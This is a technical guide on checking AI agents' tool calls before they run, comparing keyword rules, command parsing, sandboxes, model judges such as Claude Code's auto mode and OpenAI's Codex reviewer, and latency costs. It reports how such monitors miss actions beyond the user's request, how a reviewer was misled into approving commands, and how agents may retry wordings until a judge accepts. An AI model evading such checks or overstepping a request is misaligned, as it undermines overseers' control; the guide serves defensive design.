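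Keyword rules usually fail for simpler reasons than theoretical limits. A check could open `cleanup.sh` and find a line that deletes `/exports`, but the keyword rule misses that line because it isn't given the file's contents.

### When a harmless query contains a forbidden word

Keyword rules also block text that only looks dangerous. Suppose the shop's agent searches customer messages for people who want to close their accounts:

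```
SELECT id FROM messages WHERE body LIKE '%delete my account%'
```

A rule against the word "delete" can block a query that only reads data, because the word may appear in quoted text. Querycop, a tool that checks queries on their way to a database, avoids this error by blanking out text inside single quotes before it looks for keywords. According to Querycop's *Known Limitations*, it leaves the text visible if the closing quote is missing, because it cannot determine where the data ends. The database systems PostgreSQL and MySQL also have different rules for where some comments end, and Querycop treats the ambiguous text as code that will run. Both choices allow more false alarms to avoid missing forbidden commands.

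Querycop does not analyse what a query means. A query can call a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database) whose name does not reveal that it deletes data. Querycop therefore recommends combining keyword matching with access rules and risk scoring.

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) report the same kind of false alarm from their own check, which wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless tool calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with conditions joined by OR, which one of the check's patterns treats as a sign of an attack. The shop would use a query like that to find orders that are late or damaged. An agent that mostly writes such queries could get far more false alarms than 1.2%. The team suggests exempting the affected tool from that pattern, which would still apply to other tools.

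### Replace the shell with narrow tools

The strongest defence is to give the agent no shell access. For the drafts, a developer could write a function, `delete_drafts(year)`, that accepts only a whole number. The agent would then carry out the employee's request by calling `delete_drafts(2025)`. It could not delete all of `/exports` or run the cleanup script, because no value of `year` would do either. It could still pass 2026, so a check has to compare the year with the employee's request.

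The function's code should build the folder's path itself and delete the files directly. If it pastes an argument into a shell command, the shell interprets that argument, and the text may again not show what the command will do.

Checks can also use labels attached to typed tools. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a connected tool whose description marks it as destructive. This safeguard depends on accurate labels, as Xu and colleagues' tests with mislabelled tools confirmed.

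A typed tool restricts the agent only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic calls shell rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". For web access, it suggests denying the shell's download programs and giving the agent a separate fetch tool with a list of permitted domains. It also warns that the fetch tool alone does not prevent network access, because an agent with a shell can still use other programs to reach any address.

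Typed tools require someone to foresee each operation. A support agent may need only a dozen operations, but a coding agent has to run builds, tests and installers that differ between projects. A team building a coding agent can write typed tools for the riskiest operations, such as deletions and deployments, and put stricter limits on the commands the agent still runs in the shell.

### Accept only commands that the check can parse in full

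Parsing a command means breaking it into parts according to the language's grammar. The shell's grammar is large, but many everyday commands use only a small part of it. A check can accept commands that stay within that part and refuse or escalate all others.

OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the documentation for Codex, describes a check of this kind.

1. Codex tests whether a script consists only of plain words joined by four operators. These run commands one after another, run a command only if the previous one succeeded or failed, or pass one command's output to the next.
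2. If so, Codex parses the script and splits it into separate commands.
3. It compares the beginning of each command with the team's rules. A rule can allow a command, ask the user or forbid the command, and the strictest result decides for the whole script.
4. If the script contains anything more complex, such as a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex does not split it. It applies the rules to the whole script as if it were one command.

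The last step prevents a rule that allows one harmless program from approving a script that also does something else. For the same reason, a rule that forbids a program no longer matches a script that contains it. The outcome then depends on the default for unmatched scripts, which a careful team would set to escalate. OpenAI describes these rules as experimental, and they determine only what Codex may run outside its sandbox.

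Claude Code also splits compound commands into parts. Allow rules must cover every part that would otherwise need approval, and Claude Code blocks the whole command if any part matches a deny rule. If it cannot fully parse a command, it does not treat the command as read-only and asks for approval. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because they are too long for its analysis to parse.

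The shop could accept `rm -r` only when it is followed by one plain path inside `/exports/drafts`. This rule would allow the command for the 2025 drafts and block the one for all of `/exports`. It would also allow the 2026 command, because it does not take the employee's request into account.

`./cleanup.sh` is a single plain word, so it is easy to parse, but parsing it does not show what the script does. The check should escalate any program that is not on a list of programs with known effects. It also needs to resolve each path to its real location, because a folder inside `drafts` can be a link to somewhere else. For its file tools, Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the requested path and the real location match, and a deny rule if either matches.

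A check that allows only a small grammar raises false alarms on ordinary work, because people and agents use wildcards and variables all the time. Returning a reason helps here too, for example a message that the agent should list the files by name or send separate commands.

### Normalize the text before matching

A team that cannot restrict the grammar this far can convert commands to a standard form before applying its keyword rules. Claude Code, for example, removes a fixed set of wrappers, such as a program that runs another program with a time limit, so a rule about running tests matches with or without the time limit.

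Claude Code also applies allow rules more cautiously than deny rules. When a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule matches whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones. Other checks could work the same way, so that rewriting a command makes it easier to block and harder to approve.

Even with this rewriting, Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the rule does not match the same program in a different form. A rule against reading a file covers the file commands that Claude Code recognizes but not a Python script that opens the file. Anthropic recommends operating-system isolation for limits that must hold however a command is written.

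AgentTrust has a more elaborate normalizer, with nine ways of rewriting shell text, none of which run the command. It keeps the original text x as well as the set of rewritten versions, N(x), and applies the rules to all of them. The most severe result counts:

severity(x) = max { rule severity of y : y ∈ {x} ∪ N(x) }

An extra version can therefore only change an "allow" to a "block", so normalizing may add false alarms but not misses. Yang acknowledges that deeply nested disguised commands can still get through, because the normalizer may resolve only the outer layer.

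Normalization does not change the four deletion commands, which are already in plain form. It would have helped if the agent had put `/exports` in a variable and then used that variable to delete the folder. It cannot help with `./cleanup.sh`, because the deletion is in a separate file.

### What the tests of AgentTrust and Aegis measured

After normalizing a command, AgentTrust searches it for 42 risk patterns and applies 170 rules. It then allows the action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review, which it also does if an internal error occurs. By default, it allows any action that matches no rule or pattern, so it lets unfamiliar dangers through unless the developer changes that setting.

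Yang wrote the check, both test sets and the labels. The smaller set has 300 actions, split evenly across six areas such as file operations and credentials. The larger one has 630, including builds, cloud administration, attacks and disguised commands. A miss in these tests is an action labelled "block" that AgentTrust allowed or only warned about, and a false alarm is any result other than "allow" for a harmless action.

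| | 300 actions | 630 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, without the normalizer | 5.4% | 15.7% |
| Missed, with the normalizer | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| False alarms, with the normalizer | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The normalizer made no difference on the smaller set, which contains few disguised commands. On the larger set, it reduced misses from 54 to 22 of the 344 dangerous actions. This is good evidence that normalizing helps against the disguises Yang thought of. Adding a model judge to check everything the rules did not block cut misses on this set to 0.3% and raised false alarms to 4.8%.

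A new user would probably see higher miss rates than these. Yang wrote the larger set after freezing an earlier version of the rules, but then added rules for cases that version had missed and kept those cases in the test. Yang acknowledges that the result does not show how AgentTrust performs on unseen commands. Nobody else checked the labels, and some totals do not agree. Yang reports the overall accuracy on the larger set as both 96.7% and 95.4%, and the number of disguised commands as about 95, although the counts for the five batches add up to 120.

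At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a coding agent that runs 500 harmless commands a day would trigger about ten unnecessary warnings, blocks or reviews.

Some of the remaining errors occurred because a text rule lacks the necessary information. AgentTrust missed software packages with names that imitate well-known ones, because recognizing them requires a database of package names. It also misclassified uploads that were harmful only if they contained sensitive data.

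Aegis checks more than shell commands. It extracts all text from a call's arguments, up to 32 levels deep, and matches it against 22 patterns in seven categories. It then applies the developer's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. If the arguments are too deep or numerous to extract completely, Aegis flags the call as suspicious, which is safer than checking only the part it could extract.

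Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and Aegis blocked all of them. Only eight were shell attacks and eleven were database attacks. The attack categories largely match those of Aegis's patterns, so the result mainly confirms that the patterns work as intended. A check that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48, even if they were a random sample of real attacks. The team acknowledges that Aegis may miss new variants.

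The two evaluations used different tests, so Aegis's lack of misses doesn't show that it is better than AgentTrust. A team choosing between them would have to run both on its own commands.

### Limit what the command can do

Isolation limits what a command can do regardless of its text, which makes it a useful layer beneath any check on that text. When a program tries to delete a file, the operating system checks whether the file is in a folder where the program may write, and refuses the deletion if it is not. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and every process they start, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

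Suppose the shop lets the agent's shell write only in `/exports/drafts`. The command to delete the 2025 drafts works. `rm -r /exports` deletes the drafts from every year but fails on the final reports. `./cleanup.sh` can run without anyone reading it first, because it can delete only drafts. A command that deletes the 2026 drafts by mistake still works, unless the application limits writing to the 2025 folder for this task.

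Database permissions work the same way. If the agent's account has read-only access, the database refuses a deletion however the agent writes it, but still runs a search for the text "delete my account". The developer should also make sure that no stored procedure the account can call runs with broader rights. Because the database also refuses legitimate deletions from this account, those need a typed tool with its own narrow credential.

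Network limits reduce the damage a command can do elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex runs with network access off by default and usually limits local commands to the current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of permitted domains.

Isolation can also keep credentials, such as the token in the PocketOS case, out of the agent's reach. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them. By default, however, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, though the user can block those files.

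A developer who relies on Claude Code's sandbox has to check several other settings too.

- The sandbox is off by default.
- If a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox unless the developer sets `failIfUnavailable`.
- When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside, usually after an approval step. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents this.
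- The sandbox covers shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools and any connected MCP servers run outside it.

Some legitimate programs also fail inside the sandbox. Docker, which runs software in containers, is incompatible with it, and most database clients cannot connect from inside it. The usual remedy is to exempt the program, which then runs with the user's full access. An exemption should therefore cover one specific command where possible, because a broad exemption for Docker would allow everything Docker can do.

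Isolation does not prevent an agent from taking a wrong action inside the permitted area. Anthropic cautions that an agent can still modify code in a project folder it can write to, and that data the agent can read can leak through any permitted network access. The shop still needs backups of its drafts.

### Keep keyword rules for undisguised accidents

Keyword rules are still worth having alongside these defences. They are easy to write and run in well under a millisecond. They are also suited to catching accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake usually writes the command in its ordinary form, as with `volumeDelete` in the PocketOS case.

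OpenAI uses rules for a similar purpose internally. Its *Running Codex safely* describes rules that let common harmless commands run without approval and can block specific dangerous ones or send them for review. Engineers then spend less time approving routine work.

Successive versions of AgentTrust suggest how much a longer list of rules can help. On the 300 actions, a version with 22 rules gave the right result 44.3% of the time, and the next version, with 68 rules and broader patterns, reached 94.0%. Going from 86 rules to 170 lowered accuracy on the same actions slightly, from 97.7% to 97.0%. A team with different commands would probably see a smaller improvement at first, because Yang wrote both the rules and the tests.

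Keyword rules should deny or escalate commands but never approve them, because the absence of a match is not evidence that a command is safe. Automatic approval requires a list of permitted operations and a command that the check can parse in full. AgentTrust lets a developer change the default for unmatched actions from "allow" to "review", which is the better setting when mistakes are hard to reverse.

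A rule is more useful if it comes with an alternative. AgentTrust can propose a safer command when it blocks one, and a Codex rule can include a reason with a recommended replacement. In the shop, the rule against `rm -r` could include a recommendation to call `delete_drafts` with the year the employee asked for, so that a false alarm delays the task only briefly. A keyword rule can't determine whether `./cleanup.sh` is safe. A person or a model judge has to read the script, so the check needs to supply the file's contents along with the command.

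## Decide which calls a model should judge

A model judge can read a script such as `cleanup.sh`. It can also compare `rm -r /exports/drafts/2026` with the employee's request and detect that the employee asked for 2025.

### What a judge adds and what it gives up

A fixed rule tests fields that a developer chose in advance, while a judge considers the request, the history and the proposed call together to decide whether the call fits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule that permits cancelling jobs would allow that call, but a judge can consider that the user never named the job and that it might belong to someone else.

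In exchange, the developer gives up repeatable decisions, because a language model, unlike OAP, may decide differently when it receives the same inputs twice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Shall We Approve?* that the judge in their system can vary from run to run and misread its evidence.

A developer who uses a model as the judge also can't state in advance exactly what the agent will be kept from doing. With an allowlist of three recipients, the developer can promise that the agent will pay nobody else as long as the check runs, whereas with a judge they can only report how often it was wrong in past tests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that the reviewer OpenAI built for Codex "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Their red-teaming found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer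 into approving a command.

Judges can be wrong about plain facts too. One missed about a third of the confirmed transfers in the APort Vault benchmark, so a check should not rely on a judge for facts that a payment record contains. A judge may also return no verdict. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guard models respect authorization, a model limited to four tokens of output gave no valid verdict on 67 of 160 inputs. When this happens, the check should deny the call, as MetaPermit does, or send it to a person.

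### A gate that splits the work between code and a judge

*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, which asks a judge model narrow questions and does the arithmetic in code. Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy. For each tool that changes data, it writes yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and a Python function. When the agent proposes a change, the "write gate" handles it in four steps.

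1. **Code.** The function reads the call and earlier tool results, and lists any violations that the records establish. For an airline, it can work out how many hours ago a customer booked a flight. If a record is missing, it reports no violation.
2. **Judge.** A model called Kev-27B answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the cancellation and confirmed its details. It returns a probability for each answer without generating text.
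3. **Rule.** The gate counts an answer as "no" only if P(yes) ≤ 0.05, and otherwise counts it as "yes". It flags the call if the code found a violation or the answers do not satisfy the rule.
4. **Feedback.** The agent receives the violations and failed questions. It can then correct the call, ask the user for information or explain why it cannot help.

After two revisions, the gate lets the next proposal through without checking it. This keeps an agent from getting stuck in a benchmark, but it also allows a persistent agent to get a bad call past the gate. A shop using this design for refunds should send the third attempt to a person.

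The study compared agents with and without JevAct on three benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks solved, counting a task only if the agent solved it in all three of its runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents that improved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 50 | 4 of 6 | −4.0 to +10.0 |
| Telecom support | 114 | 8 of 8 | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| BFCL function calls | 800 | 9 of 9 | +0.1 to +9.6 |

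On BFCL, five of the nine agents solved fewer tasks at least once in three runs, although all nine became more consistent.

The telecom gains are weak evidence that JevAct stops wrong calls. The agent's main failure in telecom was giving up too early, and JevAct has a separate check for untried troubleshooting steps. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer, with a score change of −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

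The airline tasks are closer to the shop's refunds. In a single run with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57% with only the judge's questions, 68% with only the code checks and 72% with both. Most of the gain came from the code checks, which need no judge. Flagging every change once, without examining it, left the success rate at 50%. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, random flags helped as much as the full gate, so part of the benefit can come from making an agent try again.

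The study also ran the judge's questions on 260 labelled airline calls. The judge caught 32 of the 101 wrong calls and falsely flagged 2 of the 159 proper ones. Forty-two of the wrong calls broke none of the rules the questions checked, because they covered the airline's policy and not the user's request. A refund on order 1028 could pass for the same reason, unless the shop added a question about whether the customer meant that order.

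### Choose what the judge sees

The text that misled an agent can also influence the judge, so developers often withhold some of it from the judge. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judge on agents that use skills, which are reusable written instructions for common tasks. Harmless skills raised the agents' success on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agents took an unsafe action by the same amount.

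The team then added a guard that judged each tool call before the call ran. The guard received the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's definition and notes on the tool's effects. It did not receive the text of the skills, the agent's reasoning or the benchmark's safety labels. If the guard failed, the call was blocked, and any block ended the run. The table gives the results for an agent with skills.

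| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, without → with guard | Ordinary tasks solved, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% → 44.0% | 70.3% → 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% → 6.9% | 79.0% → 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% → 20.0% | 60.0% → 52.3% |

The guard prevented a large share of the unsafe runs, but many remained on two of the benchmarks. Its false alarms were damaging because a blocked agent could not try another approach. A language model also scored some of the violations, so the guard and the scoring may miss the same ones. The unsafe runs all began with harmful requests, such as putting a phone in a microwave, so the test does not show how well the guard would detect a wrong order number in a legitimate request.

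Anthropic withholds more from the classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, because explanations could contain persuasive excuses and outputs could contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Also withholding the user's messages made it miss fewer of these actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

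Without tool outputs, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found a job's identifier in a search or made it up. A judge at the shop would have the same problem with order 1082 if the customer had mentioned only a broken lamp. Ordinary code can look up the order and give the judge its contents and owner, as with confirmation screens.

For shell commands, the judge may also need to know what the command does. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a requested command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They tested the same judge several times, varying the evidence it was given.

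| Evidence given to the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More dialogue made the judge more cautious but no better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Seeing a command's observed effects helped it tell them apart. The Caper system obtains these effects by running the command in an isolated container without network access and recording what changes. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

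This would work well for `cleanup.sh`, because the judge would see which reports disappeared. It would not work for a real payment or e-mail, which Caper cannot undo. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system, such as by writing a script that behaves harmlessly when it detects the container.

### What auto mode misses

Claude Code's auto mode allows read-only tools and file edits inside the project without sending them to its classifier, which judges most other actions, including shell commands. In the version Anthropic first described, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and erred towards blocking. The second reasoned about the actions the first had flagged and could allow them.

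| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it represents only about 9 of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

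In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. The classifier therefore has trouble determining whether a request covers an action, which is the question that most needs a judge.

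In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 proper ones (19.8%). Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the proper ones.

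These percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier. If a developer exempts some actions to save time, the harmful ones count toward the check's miss rate. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the results do not measure the miss rate in everyday use. But they show that a classifier with a low error rate on ordinary traffic can do badly when the user's instructions are vague.

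*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic could not tune the classifier to those. Apollo's attacks differ from both the 52 real actions and the ambiguous requests, so the improvement may not carry over to either.

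### When mistakes are rare, most flags are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are wrong, and a judge misses 20% of wrong calls and falsely flags 1% of proper ones. It catches 8 wrong calls and flags about 100 of the 9,990 proper ones, so only 8 of its about 108 flags, or 7%, are right.

In general, let π be the share of calls that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

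π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

When π is small, even a low f can produce more false flags than correct ones, because nearly all calls are proper. With auto mode's published rates of 17% and 0.4%, the same 10,000 calls would produce about 8 correct flags and 40 false ones. That is a large improvement, but five out of six flags would still be false.

The shop could reduce flags by judging only calls that it cannot reverse. If 500 of the 10,000 calls are irreversible, the effect depends on how many of the 10 wrong calls are among those 500.

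| | All 10,000 calls | 500 irreversible calls, 5 wrong | 500 irreversible calls, 0.5 wrong on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls caught | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 45% | 7% |

False alarms fall from 100 to 5 in both cases. A flag is more likely to be right than before only if irreversible calls are wrong more often than other calls, as in the middle column. If mistakes are spread evenly, flags are rarer but no more reliable. Either way, the judge no longer catches mistakes in reversible calls, so the shop needs backups and a working way to undo those calls.

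OpenAI uses a sandbox to reduce the number of actions its reviewer model must judge. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. OpenAI does not report how many of the seven denials were correct. In separate synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went beyond the request.

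The number of denials is a poor measure of a judge's value. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions a customer with denials in roughly 10% of session transcripts, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". If dangerous calls are rare, many of those denials could be false alarms.

### Divide the work between rules, a judge and a person

The evidence needed for a decision determines who should make it. A fixed rule should decide when a developer can write the test using only the call and trusted records. A model should judge whether a call fits the request when that depends on the meaning of a conversation. A person should decide when a mistake would be serious and the evidence leaves real doubt.

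| Proposed action at the shop | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund more than the remaining balance | Fixed rule | The payment record gives the answer |
| Refund an order other than the one selected on the support form | Fixed rule | The form identifies the order |
| Delete the 2026 drafts after a chat message about 2025 | Model judge | The answer depends on the message |
| Refund "my last order" when two orders fit | Customer | Only the customer knows which one they meant |
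| Delete a production database | Authorized employee | A mistake could stop the business |

The fixed rules should run first, and a judge's approval should never override their denials. Otherwise a message that persuades the judge could remove a limit the developer had promised to enforce. Running the rules first also leaves the judge fewer calls to examine, which reduces the delay it adds.

The rule for when to ask a customer can be adapted to decide when to send a flag to a person. Let s be the share of flags that are right and h the chance that the reviewer recognizes a wrong call. L is again the loss from a mistake, and c is now the cost of the review. If the call would otherwise run, sending it to a person is worthwhile when

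s × h × L > c

Suppose reviewing a flagged call costs $2 and the reviewer always recognizes a wrong call. When 7% of flags are right, the review pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than about $27. When 45% are right, the threshold falls to about $4.50. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the wrong calls, both thresholds double.

### What false alarms do to the reviewer

An employee who received all 108 flags from the shop could approve every one and be right 93% of the time. They would have little reason to look closely at each new flag, so h is likely to fall as false alarms accumulate.

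Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test how well people review commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode's classifier. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

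The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose, so people reviewing their own systems might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

Adding human review after the classifier would have helped little in this experiment. The testers rejected only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. A person who received only a few doubtful calls might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

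Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the check off. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had created a rule that let any code in a particular programming language run without approval, which permits almost any action. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had done the same for Python.

A check can interrupt reviewers less often by first returning the denial to the agent with a reason. Anthropic's auto mode does this and involves a person only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the session is unattended, it ends at that point. When a call is ambiguous and could do serious damage, the check should send it straight to a person, because an agent that tries again may find a wording that the judge accepts.

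Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may not mean that users review plans more carefully, because plans also give them more to disagree with. Still, the gap suggests that the shop should ask an employee to approve one plan for a database migration, with the affected databases listed, instead of dozens of separate commands. The check would have to compare each command with the approved plan and ask the employee again if the agent departed from it.

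## Set a time budget for checks that block the agent

A synchronous check delays every call that waits for it, and a long task can contain dozens of calls. A developer can limit the total delay by setting a time budget, such as ten seconds per task, and choosing checks that fit within it.

### The parts of the delay

When a check runs on another server, its delay is roughly

delay = network + lookup + evaluation + signing + inference

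The agent waits while the call travels to the server and the answer travels back. In between, the server looks up the agent's permissions, evaluates the rules and signs the decision. If a model judge takes part, the agent also waits for the model to produce its verdict.

Uchibeke gives an approximate breakdown of the delay for OAP's hosted service, which doesn't use a model to make decisions. It takes 20 milliseconds (ms) to look up the passport, 15 to evaluate the policy, 10 to sign the decision and about 8 to handle the web request, for a total of about 53 ms. This excludes network travel between the agent and the service. With a 40 ms round trip, the agent would wait about 93 ms.

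OAP saves about another 9 ms by writing its log entry after it returns the decision. A crash between the two steps could leave an action without a stored record, so for refunds a shop might accept the extra 9 ms and write the log entry first.

Moving a check onto the agent's own computer removes the network trip but doesn't always save time. OAP's local version took a median of 174 ms per check because it started a new Python process each time. A developer could probably avoid most of that delay by keeping one process running.

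### What the published figures cover

The table lists measurements for four of the checks. The 95th percentile is the delay that 95% of calls do not exceed.

| Check | Median | Slower calls | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 1.72 ms | Not given | All processing on one computer, with no network |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms | 14.7 ms (95th percentile), 23.1 ms (99th) | A local deployment, including the web request |
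| OAP, hosted | 53 ms | 71–77 ms (99th) | The server's work, without the client's network trip |
| IntentFlow | 63.6 ms | 242.2 ms (95th) | One decision, without the model call that writes the intent contract |
| OAP, local | 174 ms | 358 ms (99th) | The decision and the start of a Python process |
| AgentTrust with a judge | 1,461 ms | Not given | The rules and a call to a hosted model |

Microsoft gives a rougher figure for Foundry, its platform for building agents. Each "intervention point", a stage such as a tool call or a tool's response where Foundry can scan content, adds about 50 to 100 ms. The delay varies with the length of the content and the number of active controls. The figure comes from a copy of Microsoft's documentation on another website, so developers should confirm it before relying on it.

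These numbers do not show which check is fastest, because they include different parts of the delay and come from different machines, and the checks do different work. For example, OAP signs each decision, and IntentFlow traces each argument to its source. OAP takes about 15 ms to evaluate a pack of typically three to eight rules, while AgentTrust applies 170 rules and its risk patterns in about 0.3 ms, so the number of rules does not explain the difference.

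The software around a model also affects how long a check takes. In Yang's tests, a plain judge took a median of 1,345 ms, while NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit took 3,558 ms on the same actions with the same model.

A median can also hide most of the delay. On Yang's larger test set, AgentTrust with a judge had a median delay of only 8.6 ms. The rules alone blocked about half of the actions in around 2 ms each, and the other half waited about 1.6 seconds on average for the judge. The average over all actions was therefore roughly 0.8 seconds. In ordinary use, nearly all calls are legitimate, so the rules would block very few and nearly every call would wait for the judge.

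A developer should therefore time the check on the agent's own calls, from when the framework holds a call until it releases the call. A surprisingly short delay is worth investigating, because Foundry's controls on tool calls work only with certain tools, and a call with no added delay may not have been checked.

### A task of 40 calls

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls one after another. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the model takes 1 to 30 seconds per step, and Uchibeke estimates that a tool takes from 200 ms to several seconds. At the low end of both ranges, a step takes 1.2 seconds and the task takes 48 seconds. The table compares this fast agent with a slower one that needs 5 seconds per step.

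| Checks | Time added | Fast agent (48 s) | Slower agent (200 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 53 ms check on every call | 2.1 s | +4% | +1% |
| A 1.5-second judge on every call | 60 s | +125% | +30% |
| The 53 ms check on every call and the judge on 4 calls | 8.1 s | +17% | +4% |

The fast check adds little delay in either case. The judge more than doubles the fast agent's time if it examines every call, but the delay becomes acceptable when it examines only a tenth of them.

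For N calls, a fast check that takes f seconds, and a judge that takes j seconds and examines a share r of the calls, the added time is

N × (f + r × j)

With a budget of ten seconds, the judge can examine five of the 40 calls. If eight calls need a judge, the developer should raise the budget or replace some of those calls with narrower tools. Otherwise, three of them would go unjudged because of the time limit, regardless of their risk.

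The calculation requires average delays. OAP's delays vary so little that the median can stand in for the average, but IntentFlow's 95th percentile is almost four times its median, so multiplying its median by 40 would probably underestimate the total. The developer also has to count every check on a call. If Foundry scans both the tool call and the tool's response, 40 calls pass through 80 intervention points, which adds 4 to 8 seconds.

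If an employee takes a minute to approve one call, the task is delayed as much as it would be by a judge on all 40 calls. Aegis, built by Yuan and colleagues, checks every two seconds whether the employee has decided, so the agent waits about one more second on average after the employee clicks.

Rare delays become common over a whole task. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 calls exceeds the 99th percentile is

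1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

This hardly matters for OAP's hosted service, because a call at the 99th percentile takes only about 24 ms longer than usual. With IntentFlow, about 87% of such tasks would include at least one decision slower than 242 ms. In practice, slow calls tend to cluster when a server is busy, so fewer tasks would be affected, but each of those would have several slow calls.

The checks add less total delay when calls can run in parallel. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) presents a system that plans a task's calls in advance and runs independent ones at the same time. If the 40 calls ran in eight groups of five, one group after another, the 53 ms check would add about 0.4 seconds instead of 2.1. Refunds that run at the same time still need the payment system's lock.

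### Run the cheapest test first

KAIJU also saves time by ordering its tests. Before a tool runs, its execution gate applies three tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Scope.** Is the tool on the list for this agent?
2. **Impact.** Is the action mild enough? The tool's author rates each action, for example 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The rating must not exceed the ceiling set for the task or any lower limit on that tool.
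3. **Clearance.** Does an outside service permit this user to take this action on this resource?

For a tool t with parameters p and a user u, the gate allows the call only if

t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c) and C(t, p, u) = allow

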